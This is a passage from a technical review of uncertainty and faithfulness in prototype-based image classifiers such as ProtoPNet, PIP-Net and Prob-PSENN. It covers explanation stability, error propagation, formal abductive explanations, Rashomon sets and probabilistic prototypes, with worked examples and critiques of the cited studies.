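ProtoPNet's stability was 63.8 per cent in the same test, but useless matches can count as stable. If a box covers no body part before or after the noise, both lists are empty and therefore identical, so the match is counted as stable. A prototype that always lands on the sky would have perfect stability. This may explain part of ProtoPNet's score, and it makes a stability score hard to interpret without the consistency score.

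Errors in the drawing method also affect the scores. Carmichael and colleagues scored the same PixPNet network using two ways of locating a match. With a VGG16 encoder, consistency was 44.1 per cent using enlargement and 69.5 per cent using exact receptive fields. The prototypes were the same both times, so a low score does not show whether the problem is in the prototype or the drawing. The fixed box adds to the problem because it covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, even if the vector behind the match depends on the entire image.

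Schlinge and colleagues tested gentler, more realistic changes by slightly altering brightness, contrast, saturation and hue and adding mild noise, compression and blur, all at once. PIP-Net's matches moved less and changed less in strength than those of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. PIP-Net is trained to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. The other two networks had also trained on altered photographs, but exposure to such changes was not enough to make their matches as stable. The ranking of PIP-Net's strongest prototypes still fluctuated, probably because their scores were close together. A user who sees only the top few matches could therefore get a different list after a small change in lighting. Schlinge and colleagues also report a consistency score, but it averages over all body parts, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table.

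### How input errors affect the similarity score

Stability scores describe a whole network and one level of noise. For a single match, a user would want to know how far the similarity score might move. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, give a general rule for estimating this. It treats the explanation as a list of numbers, such as similarity scores, that depend on the input. If the input changes by a small amount Δx, the explanation changes by approximately J Δx. The matrix J has a row for each number in the explanation and a column for each input value, and its entries are the rates at which one changes with the other. The uncertainty of the explanation is then:

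Cov(explanation) ≈ J S Jᵀ

S is the covariance matrix of the input errors. Its diagonal contains their variances, and its other entries show how much the errors vary together. Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The same rule applies to errors in the network's weights, with J measuring the effect of each weight.

The simplest case has one input and one output. The error in the output is then the error in the input multiplied by the slope. For ProtoPNet's similarity score, the slope with respect to the squared distance D is:

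slope = 1 / (D + 1) − 1 / (D + ε)

With ε = 0.0001, an error of 0.02 in D has the following effect:

| Squared distance D | Similarity score | Slope | Approximate error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.40 | −9.08 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.009 | 0.0002 |

The highest match scores are the most sensitive to small errors in distance, although users would naturally trust them most. The resulting error in the score is about 18 times as large at a distance of D = 0.1 as at D = 1. It is also larger as a share of the score, at 7.6 per cent compared with 1.4 per cent.

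The size of the error in D may vary, however, because it comes from errors in the latent vector, and a given shift in the vector changes the squared distance less near a prototype. If the vector's errors are the same size everywhere, the error in D is proportional to the square root of D, and the score at D = 0.1 is about 6 times as sensitive as the score at D = 1, instead of 18 times.

The rule can break down at very close matches. After projection, a ProtoPNet prototype is identical to a patch vector from one training image, so D is zero for that patch and the score is 9.21. Any shift in the vector increases the squared distance, so the slope at that point is zero, and the rule, which relies on that slope, predicts no change in the score. But if each of the vector's 128 numbers has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average squared distance becomes 128 × 0.01² =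 0.0128, and the score falls to about 4.4.

The covariance matrix also shows when several matches share the same error. Suppose ten copies of one prototype all match at D = 0.1, each with an error of 0.18 in its score. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the sum of the ten scores would have an error of about 0.57. But the copies respond to the same patch in the same way, so their errors add up to 1.8. A reader couldn't see this from a separate error printed next to each score.

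The rule also does not describe a jump in location. Suppose a prototype's best match is a head patch that scores 2.40, and a wing patch scores 2.35. An error of 0.18 can easily reverse their order and move the box from the head to the wing, even though the score itself would barely change.

Sampling avoids some of these problems. It adds random noise to the input many times, recomputes the explanation each time and measures how much the explanations vary. Chiaburu and colleagues compared sampling with the rule on two tasks, classifying handwritten digits and predicting the fuel consumption of cars. Their experiments covered feature attribution, which scores the importance of each pixel or input variable. They say the rule also applies to explanations based on similarity to examples, but they did not test this.

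The two estimates agreed whenever the noise was in the network's weights. But this test changed only the final layer's weights, so it gives little evidence about uncertainty in an encoder. With noise in the input, agreement depended on the explanation method. Occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes, behaved as the rule predicts on both tasks. On the car data, small amounts of noise did not change the explanations from two gradient-based methods at all. On the digits, the explanations from all four gradient-based methods varied just as much under tiny amounts of noise as under larger ones.

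Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that explanation methods often don't pass on uncertainty reliably. An explanation that stays the same as its input becomes less certain gives false reassurance, and one that varies widely under negligible noise can't show how uncertain the input is. The excess variation on the digits disappeared when they removed the network's ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU makes gradients change abruptly, but ProtoPNet's similarity scores vary smoothly enough that their spread must shrink as the noise does. The problem is therefore more likely to affect heat maps that use gradients, such as SmoothGrad's, than the scores themselves.

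The rule takes more computation to set up than sampling but less to reuse. Chiaburu and colleagues estimate J by changing one input value at a time, which would take about 150,000 runs for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, though automatic differentiation could reduce this. Once J is known, the rule gives an estimate for any noise level, whereas sampling must be repeated for each. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest comparing the rule's estimate with the sampling result. If the two agree, the estimate may be good enough to show to a user. A large disagreement is a warning that the explanation may be unreliable at that noise level.

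## Is the explanation complete, and would an equally good model give the same one?

Even if the displayed matches are accurate and stable, they are normally only a few of the matches the model uses. ProtoPNet's explanation for a bird photograph typically lists the ten highest of its 2,000 prototype scores. The other scores also count toward the class totals, so the ten listed may not be enough to determine the class. Another equally accurate network might also reach the same class from different matches.

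### When the top match leaves the class open

Suppose a network has one prototype for the royal penguin, its beak, and two for the emperor penguin, its beak and its yellow neck patch. Each prototype contributes to its own species with a weight of 1. Two photographs receive these scores:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Royal beak | 5 | 5 |
| Emperor neck patch | 2 | 4 |
| Emperor beak | 1 | 3 |
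| Royal total | 5 | 5 |
| Emperor total | 3 | 7 |

The network classifies the first bird as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor penguin, but the top match for both is a royal beak with a score of 5. A user who sees only that match can infer only that no other prototype scores above 5, so the emperor total could be as high as 10.

For the first photograph, listing the second-highest score is enough to guarantee the prediction. If the neck patch scores 2 and is the second-best match, the emperor beak cannot score more than 2. The emperor total is then at most 4, so the model predicts royal penguin whatever the third score is.

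This example simplifies one in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, which turns the reasoning into a general method. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's latent representation that guarantees the predicted class, whatever the remaining facts are. It is minimal if removing any one fact would break the guarantee.

To test a candidate set, the method works out the range in which the score of each prototype outside the set must lie. For each rival class, it then gives each of these prototypes the score in its range that most favours the rival. If the predicted class still has a higher total than each rival in that rival's worst case, the set is sufficient. The class totals are weighted sums, so the method can find each worst case one prototype at a time. Earlier methods, which looked for sufficient sets of pixels, needed computationally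 demanding calls to automated provers.

### Putting limits on the unlisted matches

The simplest version of the method adds prototypes in order of their scores until the set is sufficient. It gives the shortest list of top matches that guarantees the class.

A second version uses the positions of the prototypes in latent space. Its facts are distances between individual patches and prototypes, and it relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. If a patch lies 1 away from a beak prototype, and the beak prototype lies 4 away from a wing prototype, the patch must be between 3 and 5 away from the wing prototype. ProtoPNet's formula converts distances of 3 and 5 into similarity scores of 0.11 and 0.04, so the patch cannot be a good match for the wing, and the explanation doesn't need to list that distance.

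However, the network keeps the best score over all patches, so the explanation has to limit the scores of every patch in the grid, not just rule out a wing match in one. With a 7 by 7 grid, it needs at least 49 patch–prototype pairs.

Distances to two prototypes limit a patch's position further. Suppose two prototypes are 6 apart and a patch is 5 from each. The patch then lies where two spheres of radius 5 meet, and every point there is 4 from the prototypes' midpoint. If a third prototype is 10 from that midpoint, the patch must be between 6 and 14 from it. If the third prototype also lies at right angles to the line between the first two, the triangle inequality alone would give a wider range of about 5.4 to 15.4.

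The search first adds pairs to the explanation, starting with the closest, until the explanation guarantees the class. It then tries removing each pair in turn and restores any whose removal breaks the guarantee. The result is minimal because no remaining pair can be dropped without losing the guarantee, but removing pairs in a different order might have produced a smaller explanation.

### How many facts a guarantee needs

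The paper tests one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets. Each network started with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average explanation size for right and wrong predictions, and omits handwritten digits because that sample contained no errors.

| Dataset | Prototypes | Top matches needed, right | Top matches needed, wrong | Pairs needed, right | Pairs needed, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
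| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 100 | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 1,000 | 868 | 941 | 277 | 394 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 |
| Pets | 370 | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

The pairs come from the triangle-inequality version. The ten top matches were usually too few to be sure of the class, except on the digits. For a correctly classified bird, the user would have to read 217 scores on average to be sure of that. The paper concludes that nearly all of these networks' original explanations were misleading.

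That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The guarantee must hold for every combination of scores within the calculated ranges, including combinations no photograph could produce, such as perfect scores for both a royal beak and an emperor beak. So failure to guarantee a class does not prove that a real image exists with the same top matches and a different class. The sizes are better read as the number of facts needed for a strict proof. A user who only wants the main reasons for a decision could reasonably accept fewer.

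A guarantee also doesn't establish what the matches mean. If a beak prototype responds partly to compression artifacts, its score can help guarantee the predicted class while misleading the user about the reason for the prediction.

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. Some use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors. It does not obey the triangle inequality, but the angles between vectors do, so the same reasoning works. If a patch is 20 degrees from one prototype, and that prototype is 70 degrees from a second, the patch is between 50 and 90 degrees from the second, and their cosine similarity is between 0 and 0.64. In PIP-Net, each patch's scores add up to 1, so if the listed matches of a patch account for 0.9, no other prototype can score more than 0.1 there.

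The number of top matches needed depended heavily on the network's design. On the bird photographs, PIP-Net needed 18 on average and ProtoPNet 314, although their accuracies were close, at 82.7 and 83.9 per cent. PIP-Net's training pushes most of its final weights to zero and allows no negative ones, so fewer prototypes can affect a given class. Soria and colleagues conclude that such networks are better suited to formal guarantees. Even 18 matches are a lot to read, and the number varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 38.

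These explanations can also be slow to compute. For a ProtoPNet trained on birds, the top-match version took about a second per image, the triangle-inequality version three and a half minutes, and the intersecting-spheres version 41 minutes. For the networks with cosine similarity and the networks with Gaussian prototypes, both geometric versions exceeded the time limit on the birds.

### Does a large explanation signal a wrong prediction?

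In every row of the table, wrong predictions needed larger explanations than right ones. The 2025 paper therefore suggests using explanation size as a proxy for the model's uncertainty. A system could, for example, refer an image to a person whenever the explanation exceeds a certain number of facts.

Explanation size and softmax confidence are probably related to some extent, because a narrow gap between the class totals affects both. In the penguin example, raising the emperor scores from 2 and 1 to 2.9 and 1.9 would leave the royal penguin ahead by only 0.2. After the top two matches, the emperor total could still reach 5.8, so the explanation would need all three scores. Softmax confidence would also fall, from 88 to 55 per cent. Explanation size may therefore add little to what confidence already shows.

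Explanations can also differ in size when the confidence is the same. If the neck patch scored 3 and the emperor beak 0, the emperor total would be 3, as in the first photograph, and the confidence would still be 88 per cent. But after the top two matches the emperor total could reach 6, so the explanation would again need all three. Size depends on how the evidence is spread over the prototypes, and nothing in this example suggests that the prediction is more likely to be wrong with the second arrangement.

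The paper reports only average explanation sizes, which do not show how often a right prediction has a large explanation. It also does not compare size with softmax confidence. On the birds, wrong predictions needed an average of 135 more top matches than right ones. In Soria and colleagues' later tests of a ProtoPNet on the same dataset, the number of top matches had a standard deviation of 218. If sizes followed a bell curve with that spread in both groups, a randomly chosen wrong prediction would have a larger explanation than a randomly chosen right one about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. This estimate is rough because the two networks were different and real sizes are unlikely to follow a bell curve.

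Explanation size appears to separate wrong predictions from right ones far better when explanations are built from pairs of patches and prototypes, but this may come partly from the search procedure. On birds and pets, every wrong prediction in the sample needed every possible pair, while right predictions needed about 700 on average. If these figures are taken literally, size would detect almost every error. But leaving out any one of 98,000 distances, even the one between a patch of sky and a prototype of an unrelated species, could also change the class. This is hard to believe of a network whose wrong predictions can be guaranteed with about 350 top matches. The paper notes that numerical errors in standard software sometimes made the ranges wider than necessary, which can enlarge an explanation.

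The later results suggest the same. For a ProtoPNet trained on pets, Soria and colleagues report an average of 7,869 pairs over all images and an accuracy of 89.3 per cent. Even if every wrong prediction had needed all 18,130 pairs, the right ones would have averaged more than 6,000, assuming errors were as common in their sample as in the full test. The gap between right and wrong predictions would then be much smaller than in the first study. They do not report sizes separately for right and wrong predictions, or test whether size measures uncertainty.

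Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) make a direct comparison with softmax in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using ordinary image networks without prototypes. They look for a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the prediction as long as the other pixels change only slightly. For one digit classifier, this explanation averaged 177 of the 784 pixels when the prediction was right and 399 when it was wrong.

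They then took 500 right and 500 wrong predictions from a digit classifier and did the same for a traffic-sign classifier. Size was about as good as softmax confidence at separating the two groups. A classifier given both size and confidence identified errors with 82 per cent accuracy on the digits and 73 per cent on the signs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Wu and colleagues do not report its accuracy with confidence alone, so the benefit of adding size is unclear.

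Explanation size detected unfamiliar images better than confidence did. Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier grey versions of object photographs and traffic signs. A randomly chosen object photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit 93 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen traffic sign did 98 per cent of the time. But these pictures look very different from digits, and a prototype network would face a harder test with a bird of an unknown species.

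Explanation size is therefore a plausible warning sign, but there is no good evidence yet that it detects a prototype network's mistakes better than softmax confidence does. It would also need a separate threshold for each network, because 100 top matches would be unusually many for PIP-Net on birds but unusually few for ProtoPNet.

### Equally good models with different explanations

A guarantee of this kind holds only for the network that produced it. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the term Rashomon effect for the observation that many different models can perform a task about equally well. The name comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. These good models form the Rashomon set, usually defined as all models whose loss, the measure of error that training minimises, is below a chosen limit. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes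 that definitions vary. Some studies measure performance on the training data and others on data the models have not seen.

Retraining a network can change its answer, and equally accurate models can give the same answer for different reasons. One network might recognise a woodpecker mainly from its head and another mainly from its wing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a fully faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, the set of models that are about equally accurate.

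Nobody can list every good prototype network, since the encoder alone has millions of adjustable numbers. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) make the problem manageable by training one network and then fixing its encoder and prototypes, so that only the final weights, which determine how much each match contributes to a class, can vary. They also let each prototype contribute only to its own class, which reduces the number of weights from 400,000 to 2,000 for 200 bird species with ten prototypes each.

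With everything else fixed, the loss depends on the weights in a simple way. It has the shape of a bowl, and ordinary optimisation can find the weights at the bottom, w*. Near the bottom, the loss is approximately:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is a matrix that describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights that keep this expression below the limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on w*. In most of their experiments, Donnelly and colleagues set the limit at 1.1 times the lowest loss.

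Two near-duplicate prototypes show what the ellipsoid can reveal. Suppose both have a weight of 1.5 at the bottom of the bowl, where the loss is 0.5, and the limit is 0.55. If a and b are the changes in the two weights, let the loss be:

loss = 0.5 + ½ [(a + b)² + 0.01 (a − b)²]

The first term is large because changing the sum of the weights alters the class total. The second is small because moving weight from one duplicate to the other makes little difference.

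| Weight of prototype 1 | Weight of prototype 2 | Loss | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.500 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0.545 | yes |
| 0 | 3 | 0.545 | yes |
| 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.580 | no |

A model can thus rely entirely on either prototype and still be good. The data determine the prototypes' combined weight quite closely, but not how to divide it between them. The data therefore barely support giving prototype 1 half the credit in an explanation.

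### Removing and requiring prototypes

Donnelly and colleagues developed the method to let people edit models. A bird expert who notices a prototype that shows only background can ask for a model without it. The software then searches the ellipsoid for a point where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is none, it warns that the prototype cannot be removed within the limit. The expert can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight. Either change usually takes seconds because it doesn't require retraining the encoder.

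They tested this on photographs of birds, cars and dogs with six encoders, removing up to 100 random prototypes one after another. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in all 18 combinations of dataset and encoder. Accuracy also held up when they required up to 100 random prototypes to have at least an average weight. The bird networks started with 8 to 16 prototypes per species, so 100 is a small share of the total, and the test does not show that most prototypes could be removed together.

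Removing a prototype often changed the role of others. In an explanation for a photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, removing one prototype raised the weight of another from 5.0 to 9.0, even though the two looked fairly different. Users of the models with and without the prototype would have seen clearly different reasons for predicting the same species.

A skin cancer example shows that some prototypes do matter. The network had 21 prototypes, ten of which looked irrelevant or repeated another. The researchers removed nine of them, and accuracy went from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. The software warned against removing the tenth, and when they removed it as well, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

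But this prototype was indispensable only because the network had no suitable replacement. Donnelly and colleagues added 25 new prototypes, taken from random patches of training images, and discarded nine that showed mainly background. They could then remove all ten original suspect prototypes and get the same accuracy as at the start. So whether an explanation depends on a particular prototype can change with the other prototypes available.

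### From editing to uncertainty

Donnelly and colleagues do not present the ellipsoid as a measure of explanation uncertainty, and their experiments do not test it as one. It can nevertheless be read that way. For each prototype, the ellipsoid gives the range of weights found among good models:

w*ⱼ ± √(2s (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

Here s is the difference between the limit and the lowest loss, H⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix H, and j is the prototype's index. In the example with duplicates, s is 0.05 and each weight can be up to about 1.59 above or below 1.5. If weights cannot be negative, the range is 0 to about 3.07.

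Software could show this range for a single photograph. If both duplicates have a similarity score of 4, the first can contribute anywhere from 0 to about 12.3 points to the class total, and the two together contribute between 10.7 and 13.3. A user would learn that the kind of feature the duplicates share matters in every good model, but that how the credit is split between them is arbitrary.

The range has no probability attached, so it is not a confidence interval. Its width depends on a limit that someone has to choose, and allowing four times as much extra loss would double the width. Donnelly and colleagues also define the limit using training loss, which can be a poor guide to performance on new images. In a user study where they had added misleading coloured squares to the training photographs, they raised the limit to 1.2 times the lowest loss.

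The fixed encoder and prototypes are a more serious restriction. Every model in the ellipsoid computes the same similarity scores for a photograph and highlights the same patches. The models differ only in how much each match counts. The ellipsoid cannot show whether another training run would have produced different prototypes, or matched the same prototype to the wing instead of the head. A narrow range of weights could therefore make an explanation look reliable even if it would change completely after retraining. Sampling prototypes from probability distributions within one model explores more of these alternatives, but usually keeps the encoder fixed too.

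Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the same criticism of methods that vary only the final layer. They train several concept bottleneck models at once. The models share a fixed encoder, but each adds its own small sets of weights throughout the encoder's layers, so their concept predictions for the same image can differ. Training keeps the worst model's error low and penalises similar concept predictions. One model might then identify a bird mainly by its wing pattern and another by its beak shape.

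Feng and colleagues use disagreement between these models as a reason to abstain. The models are trained to differ, so their disagreement indicates how much good models can differ. Two ordinary training runs might differ less.

Applying this approach to prototype networks would raise a further problem, because prototypes have no names. A user can compare concept bottleneck models concept by concept, since they share the same named concepts, but the twelfth prototype of one network need not correspond to any prototype of another. Someone would have to decide which prototypes represent the same feature before measuring whether two explanations agree. Donnelly and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same prototypes in all their models, so their method cannot show how much the prototypes might vary.

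## What is gained by turning prototypes into probability distributions?

A fixed prototype gives a network only one typical example of something that may have several. For instance, people write the digit 7 with or without a crossbar, and either form could be the prototype. Vadillo and colleagues' model, Prob-PSENN (probabilistic prototype-based self-explainable neural network), therefore learns a probability distribution over possible prototypes for each class. It draws many sets of prototypes from these distributions and classifies the same image once with each set. It then uses the spread of the resulting predictions and distances to the prototypes as a measure of uncertainty.

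### How the model works

Prob-PSENN uses whole-image prototypes, like the network that Oscar Li and others published in 2018. Each class has one Gaussian distribution in latent space, which is a bell-shaped cloud with a centre and a width in each direction. Classification has four steps:

1. The encoder turns the image into a vector.
2. The model draws one prototype per class from that class's Gaussian.
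3. It computes the squared distance from the image's vector to each drawn prototype and applies softmax to the negative distances.
4. It repeats the second and third steps N times and averages the N predictions.

As a formula, with Rₙ for the nth set of prototypes:

p(class | image) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ p(class | image, Rₙ)

N is 30 or 50 in the published examples. The repetition takes little compute because the encoder runs only once and the model then recomputes only the distances. As in the 2018 network, a decoder can turn any sampled prototype into a picture.

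Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the Gaussians together, using a loss with three parts:

loss = τ₁ L_class + τ₂ L_rec + τ₃ L_fit

L_class penalises wrong classifications, averaged over several draws of the prototypes. L_rec measures the squared difference between each training image and the decoder's reconstruction. Minimising it keeps enough detail in latent space to produce recognisable pictures. L_fit adds up −log p(e) over the training images, where p(e) is the density of the correct class's Gaussian at the image's vector e. It is low when the images of a class lie where the model is likely to draw that class's prototypes. The constants τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ weight the terms. The revised version of the paper (2025) builds on a variational autoencoder and adds its usual penalty, which keeps the encoded data close to a reference distribution.

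MGProto, a part-prototype network, also has Gaussian prototypes, but according to Vadillo and colleagues it uses only the centre of each distribution. Prob-PSENN can draw any number of different prototypes for a class, so an explanation can include those closest to the input, whether they support the predicted class or a rival class.

### Uncertainty in the prediction

Vadillo and colleagues measure the total uncertainty of a prediction by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where p runs over the class probabilities. With two classes and logarithms to base 2, entropy ranges from 0 bits when one class has probability 1 to 1 bit when each has probability 0.5.

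They then divide the total into two parts. The average entropy of the individual predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, called mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The next table shows two images that might be a 4 or a 9. Both have an average probability of 0.5 of being a 4, but the probabilities in the four draws differ between the images.

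| Probability of a 4 in each draw | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

In the first row, every set of prototypes gives the same uncertain prediction. In the second, each set gives a fairly confident prediction, but the predictions differ from set to set. A network with fixed prototypes makes only one prediction for each input, so its mutual information is always zero.

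### Uncertainty in the explanation

An explanation in Prob-PSENN consists of distances to prototypes, and these distances now vary from draw to draw. Vadillo and colleagues use them to define two measures.

The aleatoric measure is the overlap between two distributions of distances, one for the most likely class and one for a rival. If f₁ and f₂ are their density curves, the overlap is the area under both curves at once:

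overlap = ∫ min(f₁(z), f₂(z)) dz

The measure uses the rival class with the largest overlap. A value of 0 means that the distances to the two classes never coincide, and 1 means that their distributions are identical. The software estimates these distributions from the N draws.

The epistemic measure is based on the average distance from the input to the sampled prototypes of its nearest class. It is the share of that class's training images whose average distance is no larger than the input's. A value of 0.97 means that the input is at least as far from the prototypes, on average, as 97 per cent of those images.

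To see how the two measures differ, suppose a two-dimensional latent space contains a cloud of 4s and a cloud of 9s whose centres are four units apart. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the training images have the same spread as the prototypes.

| Input | Squared distance from the centre of the 4s | Squared distance from the centre of the 9s | Overlap (aleatoric) | Quantile (epistemic) |
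|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfectly typical 4 | 0 | 16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Halfway between 4 and 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.86 |
| No digit, on the far side of the 4s | 100 | 196 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| No digit, equally far from both | 104 | 104 | 1 | 1.00 |

For a cloud of this shape, the share of training images within a squared distance d² of the centre is 1 − e^(−d²/2). The halfway input has d² = 4, so its quantile is 1 − e⁻², or about 0.86. It is ambiguous but only moderately unusual, because some real digits lie in the outer parts of both clouds.

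The input on the far side of the 4s gets a confidence above 99 per cent, like the distant inputs in the earlier softmax examples. Its entropy, mutual information and overlap are all close to zero. Only the quantile, the epistemic measure, indicates that the input resembles neither digit.

Vadillo and colleagues show the first kind of problem in a real test image. Their model used a five-dimensional latent space and 50 draws. The image's distances to the prototypes for 4 and 9 overlapped heavily, and the drawn prototypes of both classes looked like plausible versions of the image. By contrast, a picture of a pullover had an overlap of 0.004, indicating a clear match, and a quantile of 0.16, meaning that most training pullovers were farther from the prototypes.

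### Rejecting the most distant inputs

If a large distance signals an uninformed prediction, a system should become more accurate when it abstains on distant inputs. Vadillo and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and handwritten Japanese characters, each with ten classes. They rejected every test image with a quantile above 0.95. All figures are percentages, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

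| Images | Accuracy on all | Rejected | Accuracy on the rest | Errors among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.4 | 6.8 | 99.9 | about 7 |
| Clothing | 92.0 | 17.5 | 97.3 | about 33 |
| Japanese characters | 96.6 | 19.8 | 99.7 | about 16 |

Out of 1,000 clothing pictures, the model would misclassify 80. Rejection removes 175 pictures, including 58 of the errors, and leaves 22 errors among the remaining 825. Rejection catches most of the errors, but two out of three rejected clothing pictures were classified correctly, and someone would still have to check them by hand. That share was about five out of six for the Japanese characters and more than nine out of ten for the digits.

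The images rejected for being far from the learned distributions also tend to be hard for a conventional network with fixed prototypes, as with the 0.99 threshold described earlier. In an earlier version of the paper, that network misclassified 8.8 per cent of the rejected digits and 0.4 per cent of the others. The corresponding error rates were 25.6 and 9.0 per cent for clothing pictures, and 27.1 and 2.9 per cent for Japanese characters. Distance from the learned distributions therefore reflects something about the images themselves, not just a weakness of one model.

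Using distributions did not reduce Prob-PSENN's accuracy. The conventional network reached about 99, 90 and 91 per cent on the three datasets, regardless of how many prototypes it had. But the distributions may not be the reason for the higher figures in the table. In the earlier version of the paper, which did not use a variational autoencoder, Prob-PSENN was slightly less accurate than the conventional network on digits and clothing, and its advantage on Japanese characters depended on the configuration.

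Vadillo and colleagues also gave a model trained on digits 1,000 pictures of clothing, and nearly all of them had a very high quantile. This is an easy test of whether a model can detect unfamiliar images, because clothing looks very different from digits. The quantiles of 1,000 digit test images were spread evenly from 0 to 1, as they should be, since the measure ranks familiar images against one another. A quantile of 0.9 means that one in ten ordinary digits would score at least as high, but a user could easily misread it as a 90 per cent chance that the explanation is wrong.

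### A 5 per cent threshold that rejects 20 per cent

A threshold of 0.95 would reject about 5 per cent of test images if they behaved like training images, but it rejected 6.8, 17.5 and 19.8 per cent. Across the four model configurations in the earlier version of the paper, the rejected share ranged from 4.7 to 7.7 per cent for digits, from 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for clothing and from 9.6 to 24.9 per cent for Japanese characters. An operator therefore cannot use the threshold to choose how many cases to send to a person.

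One likely cause of the high rates is that the model computes the quantiles from its training images. L_fit pulls the vectors of those images toward their class's Gaussian, so the vectors of new images can land further out. An operator could instead compute the quantiles from labelled images that the model did not train on. With 600 such images of a class, the limit would be the distance that 570 of them do not exceed.

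Vadillo and colleagues also omit the most obvious comparison, between their rejection rule and one that rejects the same number of images by softmax confidence, entropy or mutual information. Rejecting by confidence might find as many errors, or more. In the worked example, the halfway input has a quantile of 0.86, so the 0.95 threshold would accept it, whereas a rule based on confidence would reject it because the model is split evenly between 4 and 9. Softmax confidence also did better than distance in Orglmeister and colleagues' network, which makes the comparison more important.

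### What the width of a prototype measures

More importantly, the distributions may not represent what the model does not know. L_fit rewards a Gaussian that matches the spread of the encoded images, so its width mainly reflects how much the members of a class differ. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows, but this width need not.

Suppose the vectors of handwritten 4s have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction. With 100 training images, the standard error of their centre is 1/√100, or 0.1. With 5,400 images, roughly the number per digit in these experiments, it is about 0.014. A distribution representing uncertainty about the centre would therefore become about seven times narrower. A Gaussian fitted to the vectors themselves would have a width of about 1 in both cases, because people write 4s in different ways.

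This affects the mutual information. At the halfway point in the example, the gap between the squared distances to the drawn 4 and the drawn 9 has a standard deviation of about 6. A gap of 3 is enough for 95 per cent confidence, so more than half the draws give one digit at least that much confidence. The favoured digit varies between draws, as in the second row of the entropy table, so the mutual information is high. By the paper's definition, this is epistemic uncertainty, but more training data would not make the image less ambiguous, because it lies between two well-known classes. Vadillo and colleagues describe the varying predictions for their real 4-or-9 image as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, which is the more sensible interpretation.

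Related work outside image classification treats width similarly. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) interprets the variance of each component in a fitted mixture of Gaussians as aleatoric uncertainty. *DAUPNet* (2026), which outlines objects in images after seeing only a few labelled examples, stores each prototype as a mean and a measure of dispersion. According to the paper, the dispersion is not a calibrated posterior variance, so it is not a properly scaled measure of what remains unknown after training. In *Interpretable Affordance Detection on 3D Point Clouds with Probabilistic Prototypes* (2025), which identifies how parts of an object can be used, the learned width lets some prototypes be more specialised than others.

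The uncertainty from a Gaussian process classifier fits the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty more closely. The classifier learns a distribution over smooth functions that assign scores to points in latent space. Training examples narrow the range of plausible scores nearby, so the variance is high where there are few similar training examples. *Human-Interpretable Uncertainty Explanations for Point Cloud Registration* (2025) uses such a classifier to recognise named concepts in three-dimensional scans. Prob-PSENN has no comparable mechanism, and Vadillo and colleagues leave to future work a Bayesian treatment of the prototypes, which would start from uncertainty about their distributions.

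### Does the quantile need the distributions?

Prob-PSENN's quantile measure does respond to unfamiliar inputs, but most of that response does not come from drawing prototypes. If a class's Gaussian has centre μ and covariance matrix Σ, the average squared distance from an input's vector e to a drawn prototype r is:

average of ‖e − r‖² = ‖e − μ‖² + trace(Σ)

The trace is the sum of the variances in all directions. It is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking of inputs that share a nearest class. With enough draws, the quantile is the rank of the input's distance from the class centre. A network with the same encoder and a fixed prototype at μ could compute that rank without drawing any samples. The distributions can still affect which class counts as nearest, and they influence the encoder during training.

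In this formula, the quantile also doesn't account for the shape of the cloud. Suppose the 4s have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input 3 units from the centre in the first direction is only one standard deviation out, while one 3 units away in the second is six standard deviations out. Both have a squared distance of 9, so they get the same quantile. Dividing the distance in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction would give them different quantiles, and the model already has those standard deviations.

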